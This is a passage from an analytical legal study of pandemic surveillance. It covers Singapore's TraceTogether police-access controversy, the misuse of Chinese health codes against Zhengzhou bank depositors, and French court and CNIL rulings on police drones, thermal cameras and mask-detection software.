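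Stopping rules can also end a useful programme too early. If England had judged its app strictly on results up to the end of October 2020, it might have scrapped the app just before a change more than doubled its effect. When a programme misses its target, data collection should therefore stop while engineers keep working on the design, roughly as Norway's regulator proposed.

In Norway in June 2020, even a well-designed trial of Smittestopp would probably have been inconclusive, because at most a few dozen users were infected. The rules therefore have to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Datatilsynet held that the more intrusive a measure is, the better its benefit must be documented. By that standard, Smittestopp would have had to stop collecting all its users' movements until there were enough infections to test it, while an app that kept contact records on the phone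 could have continued even if its benefit was much less certain.

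## Singapore and China: pandemic data put to other uses

Lawyers call it secondary use when a government collects contact-tracing data for one purpose and uses it for another. The original justification, however careful, does not cover the new use. If the police want tracing records to solve a murder, the aim is no longer to stop an infection, so the government has to apply the proportionality test again. The balancing step then has to include a further harm, because people who expect the police to see their records may avoid the tracing system and leave infections undetected.

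Purpose limitation, the data protection rule against incompatible uses, should prevent most other uses of pandemic data. But in Singapore, a general police power overrode ministers' promises. In the Chinese city of Zhengzhou, officials used a health app against bank customers who wanted to protest.

### The promise about TraceTogether

Singapore launched its tracing app, TraceTogether, in March 2020 and later handed out tokens that did the same job without a phone. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the programme, described the design in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021). The app and token used Bluetooth to record which other devices were nearby, but not their location. The records were encrypted and deleted after 25 days. Users who tested positive uploaded their records to the health authorities, who could then identify the people those users had been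 near. England's app did not allow this. A separate system, SafeEntry, logged people's visits to shops, offices and other buildings.

In June 2020 Balakrishnan said that TraceTogether data would be used only for contact tracing. By his later account, reported by the news site Mothership (2021), he learned that this was wrong after a member of the public asked him in late October whether he was certain that the data would not be used in murder cases. His staff checked and found that the data was covered by section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code, which lets the police order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation. The police had already asked for TraceTogether data once.

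Ministers then discussed privately whether to exempt the data. The public heard about the police power on 4 January 2021, when Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, answered an MP's question in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (2021). The next day Balakrishnan told parliament that he had not thought of the Code when he made the promise.

The delay mattered because the government was pressing people to join. It had announced in October that TraceTogether check-ins would become compulsory at public venues, and had made easing restrictions depend on 70 per cent of the population signing up. Pritam Singh, the leader of the opposition, told parliament in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether* (2021) that the sign-up rate had reportedly risen from about 50 per cent to 70 per cent in two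 weeks of December. He said some Singaporeans suspected the government of keeping quiet until it reached the target. Balakrishnan replied that his review had begun about a month before the MP submitted the question. That is some evidence against a cover-up, but it also means about a fifth of the population joined while the responsible minister knew his assurance was false.

The police request was lawful in that a public statute authorised it, but the statute was too broad for people to foresee how officials would use it. Section 20 covers any data. The minister in charge of TraceTogether had overlooked it, and ordinary users were unlikely to foresee its use when his assurances gave them no reason to consider it.

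### The February 2021 amendment

The government acknowledged its error on 8 January in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021) and promised a law. It introduced the *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) on 1 February, and parliament debated and passed it the next day. The amendment took effect on 1 March and also covered data collected earlier.

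Under the amendment, public bodies may use personal data from TraceTogether, SafeEntry and a compatible private system only for contact tracing. The police may obtain the data only to investigate or prosecute a serious offence in one of seven categories:

- unlawful use or possession of explosives, corrosive substances, firearms or dangerous weapons
- terrorism, including financing it
- causing or concealing a death, or deliberately causing a life-threatening injury
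- drug offences that carry the death penalty
- escape from custody, if there is reason to believe that the person will cause imminent harm
- kidnapping, abduction or hostage-taking
- serious sexual assault, such as rape

These limits override every other law, including section 20. Anyone who receives an order outside the seven categories may refuse it. An official or contractor who misuses the data faces a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, up to two years in prison, or both. Only parliament can change the list of offences. When a minister decides that a tracing system is no longer needed against COVID-19, the agency running it must stop collecting data and delete what it holds as soon as reasonably practicable.

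Some of these limits are less strict than they appear. Sylvia Lim, another opposition MP, pointed out in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) that "such as rape" gives only an example, so it was unclear which sexual offences counted. In his wrap-up speech on the Bill (2021), Tan answered that the category covered only rape and sexual assault with penetration. His reading is narrower than the words require, and it rests on a minister's assurance, like the one that had started the controversy.

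Lim also asked who would decide whether a case qualified, because she did not want the investigator to decide. Tan said that a police officer of at least inspector rank would have to make each request and the police force's Criminal Investigation Department would have to approve it. Officials at the agencies holding the data could refuse an improper request, but the new provisions do not require a judge's approval or notice to the person concerned. South Korea's statute does require the authorities to notify people whose data they collect.

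The duty to delete has no deadline. It begins only on a date set by the minister, so if the minister never sets one, the duty never begins. This is a weaker safeguard than a sunset clause, which takes effect without a further decision.

Cannataci, the UN rapporteur, still called TraceTogether an example of "surveillance creep" in a 2021 draft report. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) replied that the amendment had restricted police powers, not created them. Both descriptions are fair, because the amendment gave the police much less power than section 20 did but much more than ministers had promised in June 2020. Singh's Workers' Party compared it with section 20 and voted for it, reasoning that people's privacy was better protected with the Bill than without it.

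### The argument over grave crimes

The government first argued that the rules on police access to data should be consistent. The police can already obtain phone and bank records, which are at least as sensitive, and ministers saw no reason to exempt proximity records when lives were at stake. Tan gave the example of police using these records after a terrorist attack to find accomplices before they strike again. Balakrishnan described the parents of a kidnapped child finding the child's token and begging the police to unlock it.

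The second example produced the clearest exchange of the debate, which Fan (2021) reported in *'Trust was broken', PSP opposes TraceTogether Bill*. Leong Mun Wai of the Progress Singapore Party (PSP) had argued that the government should keep its original promise because it would need the public's trust in the next pandemic too. Another minister, Indranee Rajah, asked him whether he would refuse the police the data if it were the only evidence in a child's kidnapping. He said yes, and she replied that she would not trade a child's life for that.

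The kidnapping example is less decisive than it sounds because it assumes that no other evidence exists, and therefore that TraceTogether data is necessary. Singh questioned that assumption. The police have cameras, witnesses, informants and the other data on the suspect's phone, and he thought TraceTogether would add little except convenience. Lim doubted that the records would be reliable, since people switch off Bluetooth and leave their tokens at home.

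The example also supports a much narrower law than the one parliament passed. An exception for imminent danger to life would cover the kidnapped child and the second terrorist attack, but not a drug prosecution or a murder trial months after the event, when nobody's life depends on the police getting evidence that day. Several MPs, however, wanted the police to have more access, for molestation and for crimes against vulnerable people. Tan agreed that the data would help solve such crimes but said that they ranked below the seven categories. Once the police have access for some offences, some victims of other offences will always have a reasonable claim to the same help.

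Leong and Lim both cited Australia, which barred police from its tracing app's data. The ban evidently didn't cover records of QR code check-ins at venues. According to *Exploring the Drivers and Barriers to Uptake for Digital Contact Tracing* (2021), it emerged a few months later that Australian state police had repeatedly accessed those records. Singapore's amendment was better in this respect because it covered both the app and the check-in system.

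### What the police did with the access

The police had asked for TraceTogether data once, to investigate a murder in May 2020. Tan told parliament that the suspect's phone did not have the app, so the police obtained no useful data. In a written reply in September 2021, Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said the police had not accessed contact-tracing data for investigations between February and August that year. Shanmugam (2022), in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*, confirmed in April 2022 that the murder case was still the only one.

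For more than a year, the police had lawful access to the data for seven kinds of grave crime and never used it, which weakens the claim that they needed it. Perhaps no suitable case arose, and a power kept for a rare emergency can be worth having even if nobody uses it. But the government broke a promise in the middle of an epidemic to give the police this power, and it gained no measurable benefit.

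In *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), the government announced that it had deleted the personal tracing data from both systems, along with users' registration details, by 1 February 2024. But the police will keep the TraceTogether data from the 2020 murder case indefinitely, in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence and they have to disclose it.

It seems odd to keep data from a request that produced nothing useful. Perhaps the police obtained records from someone other than the suspect, such as a witness, and have to preserve them whether or not they helped. Tan had told parliament that the police would usually approach witnesses first, to avoid alerting suspects. The government has not explained what the retained data contains.

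Most venues stopped requiring TraceTogether check-ins in April 2022, but the minister had enough discretion to set the formal end date at 5 January 2024, more than 20 months later. Records on people's devices expired after 25 days, so the delay mattered mainly for registration details and records that users had already uploaded.

### Public trust after the disclosure

Singaporeans were unhappy about the disclosure, but very few left the programme. Balakrishnan told parliament in February 2021 that 350 people had asked the government to delete their data in the previous month, while 390,000 had joined. He reported in *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (2021) that by the end of April the programme had 4.92 million users, about 92 per cent of the population over the age of six, and only 1,155 people had asked to leave. Teo reported in *Requests to deregister from TraceTogether programme*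 (2022) that about 5,900 people had asked to leave between January 2021 and April 2022, so most of the requests came after the initial anger had passed.

These figures are little evidence of trust, because anyone who left would have had trouble getting into a restaurant or their own workplace. Huang, Tay and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence in *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools*. They interviewed 4,097 patients and carers at a Singapore hospital between July 2020 and February 2021, and used software to score how negative people's comments about tracing technology were. The comments were most negative in January 2021, yet use kept rising. By mid-February more than 90 per cent of the older respondents and 80 to 90 per cent of the younger ones said they used TraceTogether. People who visit a hospital may not be typical, and software that scores individual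 words is a crude way to measure opinion, but sentiment clearly worsened while use rose.

People could also stay registered and stop cooperating. Singh had heard of users who opened the app to enter a building and then switched off Bluetooth, though he acknowledged that some may have been saving their batteries. Kang, Lee and colleagues interviewed 12 users for *The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community* (2024), and one pointed out that a token, unlike a phone, can be left at home. As in Norway, tracing depended on both people's devices, so even a modest amount of this would have mattered. With 92 per cent of people signed up and every device working, the system would catch about 85 per cent of encounters. If a fifth of users switched off, it would catch about 54 per cent. Singh asked the government how many people did so, but there seems to be no published figure.

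The interviews suggest that the broken promise did more harm than the police access. One woman felt betrayed by the government. A 56-year-old man was indifferent because he thought only criminals had anything to fear. A 24-year-old man was happy for the state to use the data for national security, as long as it was open about this from the start. Some Singaporeans had likewise told Singh that they would have accepted the seven categories if ministers had announced them at the outset. Balakrishnan remarked that nobody would have been debating the matter if he had added "subject to prevailing legislation" in June. He was probably right, but users would not have learned from that phrase that the police could access their data.

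Evidence from Germany suggests that police access to app data can discourage some people from using an app even when this access is disclosed. *52 Weeks Later* (2023), a paper on attitudes to COVID-19 apps, reports that sharing data with law enforcement significantly reduced people's stated adoption of an app. The paper also cites Luca, a German app whose contact-tracing data ended up with the police. Survey answers do not always match behaviour, especially when an app is compulsory.

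### How China's health codes assigned a colour

Chinese health codes affected people every day, because guards at shops, stations and offices checked the colour of a person's code before letting them in, whereas a TraceTogether record was used only if someone fell ill or the police asked for it.

Hangzhou introduced the first code in February 2020, and other places soon copied it. By August, China's National Health Commission (2020), in *Health QR code facilitates China's epidemic prevention and control*, counted codes in 31 provincial-level regions. Xu (2021) describes the system in *Smartphones Out, Bye COVID-19!*:

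1. A user registered inside WeChat or Alipay, two apps that nearly everyone in China already had, giving their name, identity number, phone number, address, travel history, contact with patients and state of health.
2. Software combined these answers with the government's COVID-19 databases and with data from transport, telecoms and banking.
3. It assigned a colour. Green meant free movement, yellow up to seven days of quarantine and red fourteen days.
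4. At the entrance to a building, the user scanned the venue's own QR code, which also recorded the visit for later tracing.

Registration was voluntary in theory, but almost every public place turned away people who could not check in. The codes saved people some trouble. A resident of Guiyang told the People's Daily that before the codes he had filled in a form at every entrance, and once waited half an hour to get into a hospital.

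Local governments set the rules, so the same person could have a different status in different places. TechNode (2020), in *We read the technical standards for China's health code*, mentions that officials told a reporter returning to Beijing to switch from the city's app to the district's. National standards published in April 2020 called for encryption and users' consent, but they were only recommendations. Xu concluded that China may not have met the lawfulness condition. She also thought it nearly impossible to prove that the codes were necessary, because China used many other measures at the same time, such as tight restrictions on international flights.

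The health code colours gradually came to indicate more than exposure to the virus. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai updates rules for health code colors* (2022) lists the groups who received each one. Red covered infected people, their contacts, their contacts' contacts, people in quarantine after travelling from abroad and people from high-risk areas. Yellow included anyone who had missed the city's mass testing. An untested person might be infected, but the yellow code also penalised them for disobeying an instruction, and guards and employers could not tell a code given for a health risk from one given as a penalty.

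### Correcting a wrong code

In March 2022, residents of Fujian province complained that their health codes had turned red or yellow although they had not been near an outbreak. Some were officially registered in a risk area or had once lived in one. In a local newspaper report by Zhang Hongpeng (2022), officials explained that the Omicron variant was spreading so fast that they had assigned colours first, using bulk data to identify people who might be linked to a case, and corrected the mistakes afterwards.

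Restricting the movement of people flagged by software applies the precautionary principle to individuals, which can make sense for a few days in a fast outbreak. But anyone wrongly flagged loses their freedom of movement until someone corrects the error, so whether the system is proportionate depends largely on how quickly that happens.

Correcting a wrong health code in Fujian was slow and bureaucratic. According to another local report, by Su, someone with a wrong red code had to notify the neighbourhood committee and follow the rules on isolation and testing while its staff looked into the case. For a wrong yellow code, the committee verified the mistake, the local epidemic office stamped the paperwork and the province made the change. It was quicker to clear a yellow code by testing negative twice within three days, at least 24 hours apart, but this did not establish that the code had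 been wrong. Su mentions no deadline for handling corrections, whereas Israel's tracking statute, which also kept people in isolation while they objected, required an answer within 24 hours.

Shanghai had a simpler process by November 2022. Residents could look up the reason for their health code's colour and then appeal through an app or the city's hotline, according to City News Service's *What to do about a wrongly colored health code?* (2022). They needed supporting documents, such as a hospital discharge certificate for someone the system still listed as a patient. People who had never been near a patient had no equivalent document to prove it.

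All these appeals went back to the authorities that ran the codes. The appeals suited honest mistakes, which officials had no reason to leave uncorrected, but were much less useful to someone whose code an official had deliberately made red.

### The red codes in Zhengzhou

In April 2022, four small rural banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw money. Depositors from across China travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their savings from the regulators. In June they began reporting that their health codes had turned red, so they could no longer move around the city. Several told Fortune (Luo, 2022) that their codes had been green when they left home and changed when they scanned in at Zhengzhou's main station.

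The local branch of the Communist Party's disciplinary body announced an investigation on 17 June and published its findings five days later. It found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes. According to Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*, 446 of them received them when they scanned venue codes in the city. The other 871 were outside the city when officials marked them as a health risk.

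Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin made the decision. Feng was a senior official on the city party committee's political and legal affairs commission, and Zhang Linlin worked for the city's epidemic authority, according to Caixin Global's *Local officials punished for abusing China's health code system* (2022). Phoebe Zhang of the South China Morning Post adds that both were in charge of "social control" in the COVID-19 task force. Three other people carried out their instructions, including an executive at a big data company. Feng lost his party post, and the other four received lighter disciplinary penalties.

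Health data went to the police in Singapore, whereas in Zhengzhou information unrelated to health went into the health system, since nobody could have picked out 1,317 depositors without a list of the banks' customers. A rule that only restricts who may take data out of a health database would not have prevented the misuse in Zhengzhou. The health code also meant that officials did not need to arrest anyone or ban a protest, because station staff and shop guards across the city were already enforcing its colours without asking for reasons.

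The officials' actions fail the proportionality test at the first step, because preventing a protest about frozen savings is not a health aim. In Israel and South Korea, the aim was clearly to protect health, and only the later steps of the test were difficult.

### What Chinese law required

China had no comprehensive data protection statute when Xu was writing in December 2020, but the Personal Information Protection Law was in force by the time of the Zhengzhou case. The law, which took effect in November 2021, requires a clear and reasonable purpose for using personal data and limits the use to what relates directly to that purpose. State bodies must stay within their legal powers and collect no more than their duties require. People can demand an explanation of an automated decision that seriously affects them, and refuse a decision made by software alone. The law also allows the use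 of data without consent in a public health emergency. This exception covers ordinary health codes but not the red codes given to the depositors.

Local rules were more specific. Chongqing's health code rules of November 2021 define the code as an electronic credential showing a person's state of health for travel during the epidemic, generated automatically from the person's declaration and an analysis of other data. The rules cite national statutes on infectious diseases, emergencies and cybersecurity as their basis, and make whoever builds or manages the code responsible for it. Henan also had its own regulations, and Cao (2022) reports in *Depositors seeing red in Henan as probe made into possible bank fraud* that investigators promised to hold anyone who had abused them accountable under party rules.

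The written rules therefore gave the depositors the purpose limitation that Singapore's TraceTogether users lacked before March 2021. It did not help them when they arrived at the station, because the people who controlled the colours broke it.

### A statute and a disciplinary hearing

The Zhengzhou officials were disciplined after an investigation that took less than a week, while the Israeli Supreme Court needed more than five months to restrict phone tracking. Investigators also publicly named the two men who had made the Zhengzhou decision, which may have deterred officials elsewhere in China from doing the same.

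But it depended on publicity. Cao's *Alleged misuse of health code stirs public concern online* (2022) describes a wide discussion in which people called for stricter management of the codes. One person with a wrongly red code could not start such a discussion the way more than a thousand angry depositors with the same story could. The investigators' main finding was also limited. They found that Feng and Zhang Linlin had "decided without authorisation", as quoted by Asia Financial, which leaves open what would have happened if someone senior enough had authorised them.

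The punishments did not stop the practice. In July, Sixth Tone reported that red codes were appearing on depositors' phones again, though many turned green after a call to a hotline. The site also noted that the official announcement had not settled who was liable for invading the depositors' privacy. The officials were accountable to the party, and the depositors' only part in the process was to complain.

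Singapore's statute gives people more legal protection. Someone who receives an unlawful order for tracing data can refuse it, and an official who misuses the data commits a crime, even if the press never reports it. The government also began publishing half-yearly reports on police requests. These protections depend on enforcement, however, and public officers appointed by a minister investigate breaches. Singh had suggested an independent commissioner to monitor how the police and other agencies use such powers. Without one, a user whose data the police had taken improperly would probably never find out and so could not complain.

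The two systems also ended differently. The law required Singapore's government to delete the data, and the government reported when it had done so. China dropped most health code checks in December 2022, when it abandoned its zero-COVID policy, and left much of the cleanup to local governments. The city of Wuxi held a public event in early 2023 to destroy the data from its pandemic systems, but other places had reasons to keep theirs. Jiang and Zheng write in *Personal Information Protection and Privacy Policy Compliance of Health Code Apps* that China had developed the apps as an emergency measure, with plans to use them for broader public health services. Patients' histories could be useful to a health service, but people who registered in 2020 did so to enter places such as supermarkets, not to provide data for that purpose.

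## France: drones, thermal cameras and mask detection

In France, the authorities and their suppliers often argued that their systems held no personal data, whereas those in Singapore and China plainly did. The interior ministry said its drones identified nobody, and a company that counted masks in the Paris metro said it collected no data. If they were right, data protection law did not apply to these systems, and they needed no special legal text or impact assessment.

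The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and CNIL, the country's data protection authority, settled most of these disputes. Their decisions often depended on small details, such as whether a camera had a zoom lens or who could see a coloured light.

### What the Paris drones could see

From 18 March 2020, the day after the first lockdown began, the Paris police used a drone every day to look for people breaking the rules. According to the Conseil d’État's *Ordonnance du 18 mai 2020* (2020), the police owned 15 drones, flew one at a time and filmed for two to three hours a day. The pilot sent live pictures to a command centre, where an operator decided whether to send officers to break up a gathering. The drone also had a loudspeaker for addressing people.

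The press revealed the flights on 25 April. A week later the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a human rights organisation, asked a Paris court to stop them. The court ruled against the two groups within three days, and they appealed.

On appeal, the police relied on an internal note that required pilots to fly at 80 to 100 metres with a wide-angle view and no zoom, and stated that the drones no longer carried memory cards. Operators would therefore see a crowd but not its faces, and would have no recording to examine later. The note was dated 14 May, one day before the hearing, and the words "no longer" suggest that the drones had carried memory cards until recently.

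The judge accepted that the aim was legitimate and that a flight that followed the note would not seriously infringe anyone's rights. But no technical barrier stopped officers from using the drones' zoom or flying them lower. Under the EU directive on police data, information is personal if it relates to someone who can be identified, even indirectly. The judge therefore considered what the drones could record, and held that their images were personal data whether or not the police had identified anyone.

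This seems the better approach, because a police force can quickly rewrite an internal note, and people on the ground cannot tell whether the zoom is on. It is also very broad. Nearly every modern camera can zoom, so police who film a crowd will almost always be processing personal data. This breadth is less of a problem because police can still film if a legal text allows it.

French law requires a ministerial order or decree, issued after CNIL has published an opinion, before the state processes personal data for policing. No such order or decree existed for the drones, so on 18 May the judge ordered the flights to stop. The judge did not have to decide whether the drones found enough illegal gatherings to justify their use. The state could resume the flights if it issued the order or decree, or fitted the drones with devices that made identification impossible however the police used them.

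### Blurring the pictures afterwards

The police tried the technical solution, and by the end of August 2020 they had software that blurred the video before it reached the command centre. The drone sent clear images to a server, which found and blurred the parts that could identify people. The police used this system to film protests and other large events. The May order had not covered such filming because it dealt only with health rules. In November a Paris judge accepted the police's argument that no personal data was involved, since the command centre received only blurred images.

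The Conseil d’État's *Décision du 22 décembre 2020* (2020) overturned that ruling. The court treated blurring as one step in a process that began when the drone captured clear images, so the police were still processing personal data and needed a legal text to do so. It suspended the use of drones over gatherings. In assessing urgency, the court also noted that the minister had offered no evidence that the police needed drones to keep gatherings safe.

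CNIL had meanwhile inspected the equipment. It reported its findings in *Délibération SAN-2021-003 du 12 janvier 2021* (2021), a decision against the interior ministry that also covered police in Cergy-Pontoise, near Paris, and gendarmes in Haute-Garonne, in the south-west. The inspectors had the Paris police make a test flight and confirmed that the camera could identify people. The three forces had flown drones at 30 to 120 metres, with lenses that could enlarge the image six to twenty times. The court's order in May had mentioned only a threefold optical zoom, but CNIL's figures may include digital enlargement or other models.

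The blurring also had gaps. The pilot still saw clear images, which CNIL accepted as necessary for safe flying. The police had recorded unblurred video for criminal investigations. The ministry conceded in a note that an engineer with full access rights could recover the clear video, though it called the work laborious. It also told CNIL that technical constraints prevented it from blurring images on the drone itself.

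These decisions left the police little room to use the technical solution the judge had offered in May. A pilot has to see where the drone is going, so an ordinary camera will always send clear pictures to someone. The police could perhaps have used a camera with a resolution too low to show faces but high enough to show where crowds were forming. But they also used drones to watch drug dealing and illegal street racing, and such a camera would have been much less useful for that.

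The ministry had not done an impact assessment. In Cergy-Pontoise and Haute-Garonne, the only notice people received was a recorded voice telling them to disperse, and in Paris they received no specific notice. The ministry told CNIL that drones had become an undeniable operational necessity and that it would not give them up even temporarily. CNIL reprimanded it and ordered it to stop filming identifiable people from drones until a legal framework existed. CNIL could not enforce the order with daily fines because French law exempts the state from them.

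Parliament later supplied the legal framework. CNIL's *Les caméras aéroportées (notamment les drones)* (2025) lists the articles of the internal security code that now govern police drones. In May 2023 a judge refused to suspend the decree that put those articles into effect, finding that, given its safeguards, there was no serious doubt about its legality, according to the Conseil d’État's *Emploi de drones à des fins de maintien de l’ordre* (2023). The lawsuits interrupted the flights and led to rules for them, but the police were eventually allowed to use drones. This is a normal result when a measure fails only on lawfulness, since a government can fix the defect by legislating.

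### Two kinds of thermal camera in Lisses

Lisses, a small town south of Paris, decided in April 2020 to check people's temperatures as its public services reopened. It put a fixed thermal camera in a municipal building and gave staff portable ones to use in schools. LDH challenged both uses. The Conseil d'État's *Ordonnance du 26 juin 2020* (2020) allowed the fixed camera but prohibited the portable ones in schools.

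Anyone who chose to stand in front of the fixed camera saw a colour indicating whether their temperature was above normal. At the town's request, the supplier had delivered the camera without a memory. No employee operated it or saw the results, and people could enter the building without using it. The judge held that the town was collecting no data, so the GDPR did not apply.

In the schools, municipal staff pointed the cameras at pupils, teachers and other employees when they arrived and again during the day. If the colour indicated a fever, adults had to leave work and parents had to collect their children. These cameras stored nothing either, but an official read the result and acted on it. The judge held that this was processing of personal data.

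The first of two further, less obvious steps in the judge's reasoning concerns automation. The GDPR covers automated processing, as well as data kept in files. The judge reasoned that an electronic device that only measures a temperature is not automated in this sense, but one that also compares the measurement with a norm and displays a colour is. A teacher who reads 38.5 from an ordinary thermometer and writes nothing down may therefore fall outside the GDPR, although the teacher learns the same thing about the child as from a colour display and can still send the child home.

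The other concerns identity. The portable cameras displayed the outline of a body, but the judge did not need to decide whether that was enough to recognise someone, because the staff necessarily knew whose temperature they were taking. The setting was therefore enough to make the data personal in Lisses, whereas the Paris drones had produced personal data because of what their cameras could show.

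Since the data concerned people's health, the town needed one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR. It had no legal text defining the public interest in the checks, and the people holding the cameras were not health professionals bound by medical secrecy. The town argued that parents had consented, but it could not show that it had obtained specific consent for each child. In any case, consent could not be freely given when a child had to accept the check to attend school. The judge added that the lack of an impact assessment alone would have made the checks illegal.

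The Conseil d'État's press release, *Caméras thermiques à Lisses* (2020), says the fixed camera was treated differently because its use was not compulsory. This is a simplification, because the order also depended on there being no operator, no record and no consequence. If a receptionist had been able to see the colour and turn people away, the town would have been processing visitors' data even if most of them were happy to be checked.

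The fixed camera checks may not have been voluntary at first. LDH's *Les caméras thermiques de Lisses « débranchées » par le Conseil d’Etat* (2020) reports that the mayor first said he would personally take the temperature of anyone who refused. LDH also told the court that several town documents described the checks as compulsory. The judge assessed the camera as it was on the day of the order, so the town benefited from any changes it had made during the lawsuit.

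### How well skin temperature detects infection

The features that made the fixed camera lawful also limited its value. Someone with a fever could see the warning and walk in anyway, or avoid the camera. The school cameras could at least keep a feverish person out, so the case for them depended on how often a high reading meant an infection.

A thermal camera measures the temperature of the skin, which is cooler than the inside of the body and changes with the surroundings. A child may look feverish after running across a playground, or healthy after waiting outside in the cold. Medicines such as paracetamol lower a fever without stopping the infection, and other illnesses also cause fevers. The biggest problem for COVID-19 screening is that people can spread the virus before they have symptoms, or without ever having any, and temperature checks cannot detect them.

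Suppose four of a school's 500 pupils and staff are infected, and two of the four have a fever that day. If the camera detects 80 per cent of fevers, it will find on average 1.6 of the four infected people. If it also gives a false warning for 2 per cent of everyone else, the school will send home about ten people who are not infected. A better camera could remove the false warnings caused by exercise or cold weather, but even a perfect one would miss the two infected people without a fever.

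The judge in the Lisses case described the usefulness of such cameras for public health as disputed, without trying to estimate it, and treated that as one reason why the town had to carry out an impact assessment first. An assessment would have forced the town to consider whether the checks were suitable and whether it had alternatives. For instance, parents could take their children's temperature at home before school, with a thermometer that measures body temperature more reliably and without a town employee seeing the result. This relies on parents to be honest, and some will send a sick child to school because they have to work, but a feverish child given paracetamol at breakfast could also pass the camera check.

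### Counting masks at Châtelet-Les Halles

In May 2020, as France prepared to make masks compulsory on public transport, the Paris metro operator RATP began a three-month trial of software that estimated how many passengers were wearing them. RATP tested the software, from the French company Datakalab, at Châtelet-Les Halles, a station in central Paris that handles about 33 million passengers a year, according to The Japan Times (2020).

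The software analysed video from the station's security cameras. It detected human heads, classified each as masked or unmasked, then added up the results and sent staff a percentage. Winston Maxwell, a law and technology specialist at the engineering school Télécom Paris, compared the task to telling a cat from a dog. In *Vidéo intelligente dans les trains, bus et métros*, Maxwell (2021) points out that this is not facial recognition, because the software does not identify people.

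Datakalab's chief executive, Xavier Fischer, told BNN Bloomberg (2020) that the company neither collected nor stored data, and that the figures reached the authorities after a 15-minute delay. But software cannot detect a mask without first analysing an image of the face. The Conseil d'État later reasoned similarly that blurring an image does not change what the camera captured.

Article 21 of the GDPR gives people the right to object when an organisation processes their data for a task in the public interest. Passengers at Châtelet had no practical way to do so, because the software had already analysed their faces by the time they noticed the cameras. The operator also could not easily exempt people who had objected in advance. The software would have had to recognise them to leave them out of the count, which would have been far more intrusive than counting masks.

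Six months after the trial began, *Point d’étape sur les activités de la CNIL* (Peugeot, 2020), a review of CNIL's work, gave mask-detection cameras as an example of a technology whose basic problems emerged only after people had started using it. Some suppliers and their customers had to suspend trials that CNIL could have helped them redesign if they had consulted it earlier.

### The decree of March 2021

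The government drafted a decree that used Article 23 of the GDPR to remove the right to object. CNIL's opinion on the draft, *Délibération n° 2020-136 du 17 décembre 2020* (2020), accepted that the purpose was legitimate. The transport ministry had promised that operators would use the figures to play general announcements and decide where to send staff to explain the rules, not to fine people or immediately send inspectors to a platform.

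CNIL also wanted the draft to say that software would do the counting and to require operators to tell passengers that they could not object. It considered the one-year limit necessary because the cameras were potentially intrusive and the restriction on people's rights was severe. It recommended regularly evaluating whether the counts helped the wider health strategy.

The government issued the decree on 10 March 2021. Service-Public.fr's *In transportation, respecting the wearing of masks measured by intelligent video*, an official summary, gives the main conditions. Operators could use only fixed cameras and could not store the images or pass them to anyone else. The software had to instantly turn each image into anonymous data and report only the number of people it detected and the percentage wearing masks. It could not update the result for a station more than once every 20 minutes.

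The 20-minute rule is a technical limit that supports a legal one. If the figure changed every few seconds, staff could watch it fall as a particular group walked past, and pursue them. With a 20-minute average, staff can learn that a station has a problem, but not who is causing it.

CNIL had recommended evaluating the results, but the summary does not mention any duty to do so. That left the necessity of the software largely unexamined. An employee by an escalator could count masks by hand. If nine in ten passengers wore one, a count of 1,000 typical passengers would give the true share to within about two percentage points, accurate enough to decide whether to play an announcement. The software could cover more stations for longer, but CNIL's opinion did not compare it with manual counting. Operators could also have played the announcements everywhere without counting masks.

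### Whether anonymous counting harms anyone

The authorities had a strong case for the decree. Security cameras were already filming passengers, and staff could already watch them. The software added the percentage of passengers wearing masks, which nobody could trace to an individual. Unmasked passengers faced no penalty because of it and would never know it had counted them, so it is hard to identify anyone it left worse off. The operator could use the percentage to find out where people were ignoring a rule meant to protect everyone on the train.

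CNIL argued that anonymity in public places is essential to other freedoms, such as freedom of movement and expression, and that systematically analysing everyone's image puts that anonymity at risk. Even a temporary measure could get people used to intrusive technology and so lead to more surveillance later.

The weakness of this argument is that it could apply to almost any new use of a camera, and nobody can measure how used to something people have become. Maxwell gives a more precise version, which he calls a ratchet effect. Systems that detect masks, fires or people lying on the pavement may each pass the proportionality test, because each has a legitimate aim and a small effect on privacy. But nobody assesses their combined effect, and operators can divert each system from its original purpose. Maxwell reports that CNIL wanted parliament to consider these technologies in one general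 law instead of approving them one by one.

Once software is analysing the video from a station's cameras, the operator may need only an update to make it detect something else. A decree can prohibit this by specifying the software's purpose, but passengers cannot tell what the software is set to detect, just as Parisians could not tell whether a drone's zoom was on. Regular inspections would address much of this concern, but people may still behave differently in a station where software analyses everyone, whatever it is set to detect.

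### What French law allows in 2026

France expanded its use of video analysis after the pandemic, though for other reasons. CNCDH's *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), an opinion from the national human rights commission, describes a trial for the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games in which software analysed video in real time to detect possible threats to public safety. The trial is consistent with CNIL's warning about people getting used to the technology, but it does not prove the warning right, because the trial might well have gone ahead for security reasons even if video analysis had never been used to count masks.

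The rules now depend mainly on what the software is for. Statistical counting is the least restricted use. Guidance from CNIL (2024) allows cameras to extract statistics from images without keeping the images, and the law lets operators exclude the right to object if they meet certain conditions. Police can also use software to search recorded footage in criminal investigations, within limits set by the code of criminal procedure. Other uses of cameras with automatic analysis are prohibited in principle unless a legal framework authorises them, according to a December notice from CNIL (2024).

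Parliament has since expanded police powers through the RIPOST law, and the Constitutional Council upheld nearly all of it in the summer of 2026. La Quadrature du Net's critical account, *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), lists algorithmic video surveillance first among the law's main measures. Such police powers would not automatically cover a health measure. A transport company or health agency would need its own legal basis under the lawfulness condition.

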